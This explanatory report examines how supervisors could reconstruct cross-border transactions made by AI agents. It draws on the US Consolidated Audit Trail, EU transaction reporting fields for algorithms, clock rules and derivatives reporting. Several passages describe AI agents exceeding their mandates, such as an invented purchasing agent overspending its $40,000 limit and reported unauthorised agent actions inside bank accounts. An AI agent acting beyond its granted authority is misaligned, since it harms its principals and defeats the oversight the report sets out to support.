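# Audit trails for cross-border transactions between AI agents

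## What a supervisor needs to reconstruct a transaction between AI agents

An audit trail is a set of time-ordered records from which someone can reconstruct a transaction. Reconstructing it means establishing who did what, when, in what order and on whose authority. Accountants, courts and the parties to a dispute rely on audit trails. So do supervisors, the public authorities that oversee firms or markets, such as central banks and securities regulators.

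Supervisors may now have to reconstruct transactions made by AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as orders and payments, for a person or organisation, called its principal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, software around the model turns the plan into an action, such as a message to a supplier, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans again. Nobody specifies the sequence of steps in advance. A supervisor can ask a human buyer why they went over budget, but the copy of an agent that placed an order may have stopped running a minute later. Questioning the same model next month will produce new text, generated with no memory of the order. The supervisor therefore has to rely on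 whatever somebody recorded at the time.

When agents from different companies deal with each other, several organisations keep records, often in different countries. Reid and colleagues classify dealings between agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may run every agent, several may join a platform with agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. Each step away from a single owner leaves any one organisation with fewer of the controls.

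### How far agents already transact

Counts of agent payments can overstate how much trade takes place between independent parties. The most widely deployed protocol for such payments, x402, lets software pay for a web resource, such as a data feed, by signing a transfer of a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a public blockchain, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. In 21% of the payments, the payer paid itself or the money circulated inside a closed group of wallets. Another 64% ran between wallets linked by a common funder or a pattern in their addresses. Only 15% reached a party outside any group the researchers could identify. By value, independent trade was between $187,861, which the researchers could show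 had reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million, which they could not prove fictitious. The range is wide partly because some of the linked payments may be bookkeeping by platforms that hold wallets for real customers.

Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that consumers use AI to shop but do not yet let agents control payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Some agents have nevertheless accessed bank accounts, as Hale (2026) reported in October in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr (2026) discussed the subject in Milan on 16 November in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the speech, *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed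 Up Bank Runs* (2026), major banks report agents trying to act inside retail accounts, and the banks cannot verify every agent's identity, the customer's permission or whether the action matches the customer's instructions. Barr did not say how many accounts were involved. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), adds that the attempted actions were unauthorised and that Barr asked for explicit proof of consent to each specific action.

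None of these figures covers purchases between companies' agents, so the volume of that trade is unknown. But it is already difficult to check an agent's authority.

### An invented purchase

A Dutch manufacturer's purchasing agent runs on a model hosted by a company in the United States. The agent agrees with a Singapore supplier's sales agent to buy 400 parts at $120 each, books transport with an Indian firm's freight agent, and orders a payment of $48,000 to the supplier. The dollars pass through a correspondent bank in New York, which holds accounts for foreign banks and moves money between them. The payment exceeds the $40,000 limit in the purchasing agent's mandate, a signed, machine-readable statement from the manufacturer of what the agent may do, within what limits and until when.

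Several explanations fit the $8,000 excess. The agent may have ignored its limit. A purchasing manager may have raised the limit to $50,000 in a message that was never added to the mandate. The supplier's agent may have changed the quantity after the two agents had agreed on 333 parts, the most that $40,000 buys. Or a thief may have copied the agent's signing key and placed the order. A different party would be at fault in each case, but the $48,000 payment would be the same.

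Banks face the same problem with retail purchases. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from the annual conference of the US payments company The Clearing House, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Under that rule, the purchasing agent's provider would owe the $8,000 if the agent ignored its limit, but nothing if the manager had raised the limit. The parties that keep the records therefore have a financial interest in what those records show.

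Those records lie with seven organisations in four countries.

| Holder | Main records | Authorities that might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch manufacturer | Mandate, purchasing agent's log, purchase order | Dutch tax and customs authorities, prosecutors |
| US model host | Text sent to the model and its replies, for as long as the host keeps them | US courts and prosecutors, Federal Trade Commission |
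| Singapore supplier | Sales agent's log, quotation, acceptance, invoice | Singapore tax and customs authorities, police |
| Indian freight firm | Freight agent's log, booking, shipping documents | Indian tax authorities, Reserve Bank of India for foreign-exchange receipts |
| Manufacturer's bank in the Netherlands | Payment order, identity checks on the manufacturer | De Nederlandsche Bank (the Dutch central bank), European Central Bank if the bank is large |
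| Correspondent bank in New York | Payment message, results of sanctions checks | Federal Reserve, New York State Department of Financial Services, US Treasury |
| Supplier's bank in Singapore | Incoming payment, identity checks on the supplier | Monetary Authority of Singapore |

The supplier and the freight firm may rent models from separate hosts, which would lengthen the list. Four of the seven holders are not banks, and a bank supervisor has no routine right to inspect them, even though they hold nearly all the records of what the agents agreed.

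### Five questions

Three questions come from the definition of reconstruction and two more from the table. The additional two matter because a supervisor can use a record only if they can find its holder and have a legal right to read it.

1. **Who acted?** The manufacturer may run fifty copies of one purchasing agent on one model, so neither the company's name nor the product's name settles which copy placed the order. That takes an agent instance identifier, which belongs to one running copy.
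2. **On whose authority?** The mandate gives the limit. The delegation chain, the sequence of grants of authority from a principal through people and agents to the agent that acted, shows who set the limit and whether that person had the power to set it.
3. **What happened, in what order?** If the manager did raise the limit, everything turns on whether the change came before the purchase or after it.
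4. **Who holds the record?** The manufacturer may not know how long its model host keeps the agent's exchanges, or which bank in New York handled the dollars.
5. **Who may lawfully read it?** De Nederlandsche Bank can demand papers from a Dutch bank it supervises. It cannot give orders to a bank in New York, and secrecy or data-protection law may limit what any of the banks can send abroad.

Regulators have so far concentrated on identity and authority. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) describes officials on opposite sides of the world asking how institutions stay accountable for agents they deploy, and how they can tell whether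 a customer's agent has authority to move money. A supervisor can press its own firms for answers to both questions, but its powers usually stop at the border, so records held in another country are harder to obtain.

Many firms would struggle to show who authorised the actions of even their own agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Strata, an identity software vendor, in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The other 72% could include firms that can trace actions in most of their systems, so the paper goes too far in inferring that, if the sample is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. It argues more convincingly that a request with valid credentials but no traceable human behind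 it is more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it passes every formal check.

### How records prove things and fit together

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a value usually written as 64 characters. Changing the limit in the mandate from $40,000 to $48,000 would produce a completely different hash. If the supplier saved the mandate's hash on the day of the purchase, the manufacturer cannot later pass off an altered mandate as the original, though the hash does not show that the original was true.

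A digital signature links data to the holder of a private key, which is a long secret number. The signer keeps this key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the hash of the data to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits. The supplier's agent can therefore confirm that someone with the manufacturer's key signed an order and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot tell from this check whether the key was stolen.

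*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) combines the two techniques in a proposed log. The organisation signs each entry, which records the agent, the model, the time, the tool used and the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits an entry or deletes one from the middle, the hashes no longer match and a checking program detects the mismatch. The log keeps only a hash of the agent's instruction to the tool. For the invented purchase, it would show that the agent used its payment tool at a certain time. A supervisor would need to get the instruction itself from another source to learn that the sum was $48,000.

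A verifiable credential is a digital statement about someone, signed by an issuer, that a stranger can check. A business registry might issue one stating that the manufacturer exists and that a certain manager may commit it to purchases of up to $100,000. The supplier's agent would check that the registry signed the credential and hasn't withdrawn it. The agent needs no other information about the manufacturer, but it has to trust the registry.

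A linking key is a value that appears in two records and shows that they concern the same event or transaction. A purchase order number serves as a linking key when the supplier copies it onto the invoice. Banks use the Unique End-to-end Transaction Reference (UETR), a code that stays with a payment from bank to bank. If the trade documents omit the UETR and the payment message omits the order number, a supervisor with both files has to infer from the amount and the date that the $48,000 paid for the 400 parts. This inference is fairly safe for a single purchase, but not when there are a thousand similar ones on the same day. For requests between agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that every log entry carry one number for the whole job and another for the task that led to the current one, so that a reader can trace the requests back to their start.

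Clock synchronisation means keeping the clocks of different computers within a known margin of a common reference. Suppose the supplier's log records the purchase at 10:00:02 and the manufacturer's log records the cancellation of the mandate at 10:00:03. If both clocks are accurate to a tenth of a second, the purchase came first, but if either could be two seconds out, a supervisor can't tell from these times whether the agent still had authority when it bought the parts. Clock errors this small rarely mattered in transactions between people, but they can decide a case involving agents, which can exchange several messages in a second.

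### Why one firm's complete log is not enough

Suppose the manufacturer had recorded everything its purchasing agent did, with every entry signed and accurately timed. The log would identify the running copy of the agent and contain its mandate, but it would contain nothing about the sales agent except the messages that agent sent. A supervisor would need the supplier's records to establish whether the sales agent had authority to sell at $120 and whether it received an order for 333 parts or for 400. The supervisor would also need the banks' records to trace the payment. The manufacturer has no power to give a supervisor access to either set of records.

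The log also has to be credible to outsiders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) examines Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives a company's agents their own identities and requires each to have a sponsor, a human user or group accountable for its purpose. The paper ranks it among the most mature products of its kind. But the identities and logs stay inside the customer's own area of Microsoft's cloud, so the trail is one party's account, and a counterparty cannot verify the sponsor, the agent's permitted scope or its current status. Chained hashes do not solve this on their own, because an organisation that holds the signing key could write and sign a new chain from the beginning with a different limit in it. The substitution can be detected only if someone outside the organisation has kept a hash of the old chain.

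A single public ledger would solve the problems of custody and access but still leave gaps. The x402 payments that Ling and colleagues studied are on a public blockchain, where anyone can read the amounts and their order. The blockchain lists the intermediary that relays each payment as the sender. The researchers could recover the paying wallet from the signature, but the chain does not record who controls that wallet or what web request prompted the payment. Because of these gaps, their estimate of genuine trade spans two orders of magnitude.

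Transactions are harder to reconstruct when work passes from agent to agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the task a human approved, and its limits, must carry through to the final action, but agents in between may summarise or drop them. The Indian freight agent may receive a request to move 400 parts from Singapore to the Netherlands with no mention of a $40,000 limit. Its log would then be accurate and show nothing wrong. The intermediate logs also have to last until someone needs them. If the freight firm deletes its logs after 90 days and a Dutch inquiry opens after six months, the manufacturer's log can show what its own agent asked for, but nobody can check what the freight agent received.

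## The US Consolidated Audit Trail

US regulators faced a version of this problem in the stock market, where an order can pass through several firms that each keep their own records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets, responded by requiring exchanges and brokers to send their records to one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The database covers shares and listed options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell something, usually shares, at a fixed price. It links the records into a history of each order, from when a broker receives it until it trades or is canceled.

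Every firm that had to report was under US law, and the SEC could compel all of them. No supervisor of the invented purchase would have these advantages. Even with them, the audit trail took 14 years to go from the first proposal to full operation.

### Why separate trails failed

For decades, US regulators requested trading records from brokers on printed forms called blue sheets, after their colour. When trading volumes rose sharply in the late 1980s, the SEC and the exchanges replaced the paper forms with electronic blue sheets. A regulator sends a request, and the broker returns a file in a standard format. The file names the customer and lists completed trades, but leaves out orders that never traded and the route an order took between firms.

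The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how two enforcement settlements produced fuller records. In 1996, the brokers' self-regulatory body, now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), agreed to build a time-ordered record of orders in Nasdaq shares. In 2000, a group of options exchanges agreed to do the same for options. To follow a trader across both markets, an investigator still had to convert the files to one format and look for a shared field. Some files had no shared field, and in others it was too coarse to identify a single order, so staff had to match those records by hand.

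The flash crash of 6 May 2010, which lasted less than an hour, exposed the weakness of having order data scattered across exchanges. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest and regained much of the loss within minutes. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% higher or lower than moments before. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises futures, had to assemble the data from each exchange. They published their joint findings on 30 September, almost five months later.

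Their report gave a central role to an automated program that a mutual fund company used to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. As frightened traders pushed the volume up, the program sold faster. CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, disputed that the sale had caused the crash. The staff could explain the program's behaviour only because they learned its instructions, since the same sales could also have come from a fund manager who was panicking.

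In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in west London, with placing large orders in the same futures while intending to cancel them. They said the orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year. The Consolidated Audit Trail would not have recorded Sarao's orders or the fund's, because it does not cover futures.

The SEC proposed the new system on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, according to the timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The proposal, published as the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), would have required the exchanges and FINRA to jointly build and maintain the system. The SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported on 15 July 2024 that the system was fully in place.

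### How the system links an order

The 2010 proposal would have given each order a single code that every firm had to pass on, much as banks pass on the UETR with a payment. Brokers objected to the cost of rebuilding their systems, and the final rule allowed another method, which the industry calls a daisy chain. Each firm keeps its own order numbers. When one firm sends an order to another, both report the same routing number, which the central repository uses to link their records.

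Suppose an investor orders 1,000 shares through a broker. The broker sends the order to a second firm, a router, which chooses where to trade and splits the order between two exchanges.

| Firm | Event it reports | Firm's own order number | Routing number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Receives an order for 1,000 shares from account F-88 | B-17 | None |
| Broker | Sends the order to the router | B-17 | T-1 |
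| Router | Accepts the order | R-502 | T-1 |
| Router | Sends 600 shares to Exchange 1 | R-502 | T-2 |
| Router | Sends 400 shares to Exchange 2 | R-502 | T-3 |
| Exchange 1 | Accepts the order and trades 600 shares | X-9 | T-2 |
| Exchange 2 | Accepts the order, trades 300 shares and cancels 100 | Y-4 | T-3 |

The repository first groups each firm's reports by that firm's own order number, so the broker's two reports join on B-17. It then matches routing numbers across firms. Another pair of firms might also use T-1 that day, so the repository checks that the date, security, sender and receiver match too. T-1 joins the broker to the router, while T-2 and T-3 join the router to the exchanges. The repository gives all seven reports a single CAT-Order-ID, so an investigator who finds the trade on Exchange 2 can follow it back to account F-88.

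Now suppose a software fault makes the router report T-7 when it accepts the order. The repository is left with two unconnected fragments. In the first, the investor orders 1,000 shares and the broker sends the order to the router, with no matching record that the router received it. In the second, the router buys 900 shares on two exchanges for an unidentified customer. The repository can't link these trades to the investor, even though every price, quantity and time is correct.

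An error in T-3 would do less damage. The repository would be unable to trace the 400 shares sent to Exchange 2 but could still trace the other 600. A faulty key early in the chain makes every later step untraceable, which is a reason to check the first hand-over most carefully.

The repository can detect many such breaks because both sides of every hand-over must report it. Under the 2016 plan, firms report by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the first trading day after an event and have until 8 a.m. on the third to correct errors. A broker that combines several clients' orders into one must report which orders went into it, because otherwise the chain would stop at the combined order.

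Agents could adopt the daisy chain without agreeing on a worldwide numbering system. The purchasing agent and the freight agent would only need to log the same value when one hands a task to the other. Finding someone to link their records is harder. The repository works because US law requires both sides of a hand-over to report to it and correct their mistakes, but nobody has the power to require this of both a Dutch manufacturer and an Indian freight firm.

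### What the clocks can settle

Brokers must keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the official US time. The tolerance is one second for events that people enter by hand. Exchanges must stay within 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds).

If one broker's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and another's runs 50 milliseconds slow, both comply with the rule, but their clocks differ by 100 milliseconds. Suppose one broker records a client's large purchase at 10:00:00.060 and another firm records a purchase for its own account at 10:00:00.000. The second firm appears to have bought first, but it may have bought up to 40 milliseconds after the client, which is long enough for a fast trading program to react to the client's order.

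Within one linked order, the sequence is usually clear even if the clocks are inaccurate, because a router cannot accept an order before the broker sends it. Accurate clocks matter most when investigators compare events that no key connects, such as two customers' orders. A 50-millisecond tolerance would usually be enough to order messages between agents that exchange a few per second, but not for trading programs that act within a millisecond.

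### Following one customer across brokers

An account code such as F-88 identifies a customer only to the broker that assigned it, so an investor with accounts at three brokers has three unrelated codes. Someone who wants to manipulate a share price could exploit this by placing large sell orders through one broker, intending to cancel them, to push the price down while buying through another, so that neither broker sees the whole scheme.

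The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gives each customer a CAT Customer ID (CCID). The broker's software scrambles the customer's Social Security or other tax number, and only the scrambled value leaves the broker. A restricted part of the CAT repository scrambles that value again to produce the CCID. The same tax number always produces the same CCID, whichever broker it comes from, so investigators can follow one customer across the market without seeing the number.

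A single scrambling step would give weak protection. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them, and a computer could scramble every one and compare the results. With the second step, someone who steals the trading data also needs the repository's secret to try this.

The original plan also put names, addresses, birth dates and account numbers in the repository. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers for individuals. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. On 13 January 2026 it made both exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign individuals, companies and authorised traders, and allowed the exchanges to delete the data they already held.

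An investigator can still see that one customer placed two orders. To learn who the customer is, the investigator has to ask a broker, often through the electronic blue sheets. The SEC acknowledges that removing personal data has kept regulators dependent on such older sources. This adds delay, but it also means a regulator looks up a name only after finding a reason to. Supervision of AI agents could work the same way if a shared record held only codes and separate organisations kept the names.

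### The case against collecting everything

Critics object to how much data the repository collects. It receives the orders of millions of people who are not suspected of any wrongdoing, and regulators can search those orders without a warrant. An account's trading history may reveal its owner's finances and, to some extent, their beliefs. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports that trade groups have called the threat to investors' privacy "Orwellian".

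The other worry is that the data could be stolen. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Randall adds that a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened calls to remove investors' identifiers. Deleting the names partly answers this objection, because a thief would now get trading histories attached to codes, but someone who knew a few of a person's trades might still recognise the rest.

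Some critics want more than an end to collection. Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support* reports that trade groups want the SEC to destroy information the system has already gathered.

Investors have also challenged the system in *Davidson v. Atkins*, a proposed class action in Texas. They argue that the SEC had no authority to order the system and that mass data collection without a warrant violates the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. In February 2026 the judge agreed to keep the case on hold until 15 July while the SEC reconsidered the system.

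Regulators reply that nobody can detect manipulation across markets by watching only one of them. FINRA (2026) told the SEC in June that the consolidated trail is essential to oversight and market integrity. FINRA has an interest in the trail, since its subsidiary runs the repository, but the case of the manipulator with two brokers supports its argument. Without a common customer code, an investigator would have to suspect the right person first and then ask every broker about them. The case is a much stronger argument for the code than for a central store of customer names, which brokers already hold.

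### Volume and cost

The 2016 plan projected about 58 billion records per trading day, or 14.6 trillion a year. The repository took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. Much of the growth came from options, where trading programs constantly revise the prices they offer. SEC staff calculated that the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

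The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. In September 2025 the SEC let them scale back some requirements, and the 2026 budget fell to about $156 million, still almost three times the estimate.

The audit trail's volume grew faster than its budget, though SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". If a record and an event are roughly the same thing, there were ten times as many records as the SEC had expected, and each cost less. The original estimate came to $3.82 per million records, while the first 2025 budget divided by the events of 2024 comes to about $1.61 per million.

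An agent can send thousands of messages for each purchase, just as a trading program can send thousands of quotes for each trade. A rule that made firms report every message to a central database would therefore cost more as agents sent more messages. Firms could instead keep most messages themselves and report only the events that commit a principal, such as an acceptance, a change of limit or a payment, but a supervisor would then depend on the firms to keep the rest.

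Who pays for the audit trail has also been disputed in court. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the SEC's funding order in a case brought by the American Securities Association. The court faulted the SEC for not properly explaining why exchanges could pass their entire share of the cost to brokers, and for relying on an outdated economic analysis. The SEC issued a new funding order in March 2026, which the association and others also challenged.

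Those who paid for the system also had unequal influence over its budget. Each exchange has a vote on the committee that runs the system. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, a note by the law firm Katten, describes criticism that this gives too much say to groups that own several exchanges. In April 2026, Nasdaq and Cboe each had six of the committee's 27 members. Brokers have seats only on an advisory committee.

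### The SEC's plan to run the system itself

In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should change the system or replace it. The brokers' trade group, SIFMA (2026), answered that the SEC should pay for the system out of its own budget and then operate it directly. Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT* reports that, after the comment period closed, Atkins said investors and market participants wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding the system, and that SEC staff had been asked for detailed recommendations.

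The SEC issued its proposal, *Restructuring the Governance and Funding Model of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (Federal Register document 2026-23951), on 20 November 2026. It would rescind Rule 613 and replace it with a new Rule 17a-26. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as now, but to the SEC or an organisation it appoints. Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's budget.

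Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes the proposed clock rules, which would keep the limits of 50 milliseconds and one second and make them direct federal requirements. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. In a dispute about which of two events came first, those results would be evidence of whether the timestamps were accurate.

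Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not said when it will adopt a final rule. FTF News reports that Atkins expects the transition "would likely not be complete until late 2027".

Supporters of public funding include FINRA, SIFMA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel, according to Legis1. Nearly all of them would save money, but the savings to the public are less certain. Randall puts the proposed cut at more than $100 million a year, but the budget had already fallen by about $92 million between 2025 and 2026, and some of the expected saving may come from those earlier changes. Taxpayers would not necessarily bear the cost, because the SEC collects fees on securities sales to offset its funding from Congress.

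Giving the system a single owner would settle who is accountable. Exchanges now run it, regulators need it, and brokers help pay for it, so each can blame another for its cost. A single owner could be held to a budget, although Congress could cut that budget in a bad year and leave supervisors with a less complete audit trail.

The proposal's effect on civil liberties is mixed. The American Securities Association, which has warned of warrantless government surveillance, welcomed the proposal even though it would give the government ownership of the database. The removal of names makes that position easier to defend. But if firms keep reporting the same information, the CCID would remain, and the government would own a searchable record of each customer's trading.

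### Foreign customers and automated decisions

The system covers orders in US markets wherever the customer lives, so a Dutch investor's order through a New York broker appears in the same way as an American's. The CCID may be less reliable for foreign customers, because it depends on every broker starting from the same tax number, and a foreign customer may not have a US one. If one broker used a passport number and another used a Dutch tax number, the repository would treat one person as two.

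More often, a foreign investor uses a broker at home, which passes the order to a US broker. A foreign broker that isn't registered in the United States does not report to the repository, and the US broker reports the foreign broker as the customer. For a Dutch investor's order, the trail then begins with the Dutch broker's account. If that broker sends all its clients' orders through one account, a hundred investors look like a single customer, and the SEC has to ask the broker or the Dutch authorities who they were.

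The repository omits trades on foreign exchanges. Someone could buy a company's shares in London and manipulate their price in New York, and the repository would contain only the New York trades.

The record also does not cover the decision to trade. When an order arrives, Rule 613 requires a broker to report the customer, the order's identifier, the broker, the date and time, and terms such as price, quantity and special instructions. The rule defines the customer as the account holder and anyone else authorised to give trading instructions for the account. This definition covers one link in a delegation chain, such as from an investor to a human adviser, but not an AI agent, which is neither the account holder nor a person authorised to give instructions.

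Brokers mark whether an event was manual or electronic, but an electronic order may come from an agent, a simple program or a person pressing a button on a phone. The repository has no field for an agent instance identifier, a model or a program version, whereas European rules require a code for the algorithm behind certain decisions. A fund with fifty agents trading through one account would therefore appear as one customer sending electronic orders, and the repository could not show which agent had exceeded its limit.

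The SEC could look for the answer outside the repository. It can demand a registered broker's books at any time, but the agent's mandate and log would probably be with the fund or its model host. The SEC would generally need a subpoena to get them from a company it does not regulate, and a subpoena is hard to enforce against a host abroad. The host may also have deleted the log by then. The November proposal would not solve this problem, because firms would still report substantially the same information as they do now.

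## European transaction reports and global derivatives reporting

Unlike the US order repository, European transaction reports include a code for the software that made the decision to trade. When an investment firm buys or sells a share, bond or other instrument covered by the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), it must report the transaction to its national supervisor by the end of the next working day. Two of the report's 65 fields identify the person or algorithm behind the trade. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

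Separate rules cover derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of copper. The two sides of a derivative may have to report it in different countries, and regulators now require them to use the same number to identify it. A supervisor of the hypothetical purchase would want a code for each agent and a number shared by the Dutch and Singapore records.

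### Two fields for the algorithm

Field 57 of the EU report identifies who made the investment decision, which may be an algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) explains that investment decision algorithms choose which instrument to buy or sell. Field 59 identifies who decided how to carry the decision out, for instance by choosing the exchange. This field is needed because whoever sets the conditions of execution may be responsible for market abuse, even if someone else chose the instrument, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016).

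These fields record a person under a national identifier, such as a passport or tax number, and an algorithm under a code of up to 50 characters that the firm makes up. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *Markets in Financial Instruments (Record Keeping, Transaction Reporting …) Instrument 2026* restates the requirements for that code. The code must be unique to each "set of code or trading strategy" that makes up the algorithm and stay the same whatever the algorithm trades, and the firm may not reuse it for another algorithm.

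If several people or programs contribute to a decision, the firm uses its own criteria to name the one with primary responsibility. The FCA expects a named person to have had some practical involvement, which should discourage firms from listing a senior manager who never saw the trade.

### What an algorithm code reveals

Suppose a Dutch investment firm manages a pension fund's money. An AI agent at the firm picks the shares, and a separate program sends the orders to an exchange. The main entries in one report might look like this (an LEI is a global code for an organisation).

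| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Firm that executed the trade (4) | Investment firm's LEI |
| Buyer (7) | Pension fund's LEI |
| Decision maker for the buyer (12) | Investment firm's LEI |
| Date and time (28) | 17 November 2026, 10:00:00.125 UTC |
| Quantity (30) and price (33) | 5,000 shares at €41.20 |
| Investment decision within firm (57) | AGENT-EQ-04 |
| Execution within firm (59) | ROUTER-11 |

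The supervisor can pull up every reported trade in which AGENT-EQ-04 chose the share, without alerting the firm. If the agent bought into six companies shortly before each received a takeover bid, the pattern would stand out. It would be much harder to spot if the reports named only the firm, which may make thousands of other trades a day. Having separate codes for the decision and the execution also helps locate faults. If trades executed by ROUTER-11 have odd prices whichever agent chose the shares, the fault is probably in the execution.

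The code is not an agent instance identifier, because fifty copies with the same software and strategy can all trade as AGENT-EQ-04.

The code in a transaction report also does not show the agent's instructions or model version. Suppose the firm tells the agent on Monday to put no more than 2% of the fund into any one company, and a manager raises the limit to 5% on Tuesday. The agent then buys far more. The software has not changed, and the firm could argue that the strategy hasn't either, so the code stays the same. The supervisor sees a jump in buying with no explanation. The same could happen if the company hosting the model replaced it with a newer version. Because each firm invents its own codes, the reports also cannot show that twenty funds that sold on the same morning were all relying on one model.

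The report contains part of the delegation chain, from the pension fund to the firm and from the firm to the agent. It leaves out who at the firm set the agent's limits and whether the agent delegated some of the work to another agent.

EU law allows a supervisor to demand a description of an authorised firm's algorithmic strategies and their limits. Firms must also record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. If the change from 2% to 5% counts as material, those records should identify the manager. If the model host made a change without telling the firm, the records would not include it.

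Transaction reports don't include a code for an agent that belongs to a customer. Under the rule in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, a firm fills in field 57 only when it decides for itself or under a discretionary mandate, which is a client's permission to trade without asking each time. If an investor's own AI agent sends an order through a broker's app, the broker leaves field 57 empty, names the investor as the buyer and enters its own routing program in field 59. The fields for someone who decides on a client's behalf accept only a person or an organisation. The reports therefore don't identify agents like the ones in the invented purchase, which work for people and companies outside finance.

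### Order records and clocks

Transaction reports cover only completed trades. Exchanges and other trading venues keep records of orders, including those that never traded, for at least five years and give them to supervisors on request. Each record has its own identification code, the two decision-maker fields and a link to any resulting trade. The venue also numbers events in sequence, which helps establish the order of those with the same timestamp.

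Some venue members, such as certain foreign firms, do not have to report transactions themselves, so the venue reports for them. Under the FCA's new rules, the venue's order records must identify any algorithm such a member used, but need not identify a human trader. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026), the venue's transaction reports will use a new code, NPEX, to show that a person made the decision, but not who that person was.

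The European clock rules of 2017, which the UK still applies, are much stricter than the US ones. A firm that uses high-frequency trading techniques must keep its clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The limit for other automated trading is one millisecond, so the clocks of two such trading programs can differ by at most two milliseconds if both firms comply. For trades that people negotiate by voice, the limit is one second. Most US broker clocks have a limit of 50 milliseconds.

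The EU replaced its version with the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025), which also varies the required accuracy with the type of trading and the speed of the systems. Its preamble says that firms should document the exact point in their systems where they apply a timestamp, and keep that point consistent. An agent's log might record when the model produced the decision to buy, when the software sent the order, or when the supplier's system received it, and those times could be seconds apart even if every clock were perfect.

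### Sharing reports across borders

A Dutch firm that trades a French share reports the trade to the Dutch markets authority. That authority must pass the report to the supervisor of the most liquid market for the share, usually the French one. It sends the report through the Transaction Reporting Exchange Mechanism, a system run by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors. The law specifies in advance who receives a copy, so supervisors don't need to suspect wrongdoing or request the report.

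The automatic exchange of transaction reports between UK and EU supervisors stopped when the post-Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020, because the law behind it no longer applied. British and EU firms were still filling in the same fields in the same formats, but supervisors now have to request the data from each other under cooperation agreements. Similarly, a common log format for AI agents would not help a foreign supervisor that has no right to receive the logs.

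### One number for both sides of a derivative

Many derivatives are traded privately between two parties rather than on an exchange. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, supervisors could not easily tell who stood to lose from its contracts. A year later, leaders of the G20 group of large economies, meeting in Pittsburgh, agreed that firms should report privately traded derivatives to trade repositories, which are central databases of these contracts.

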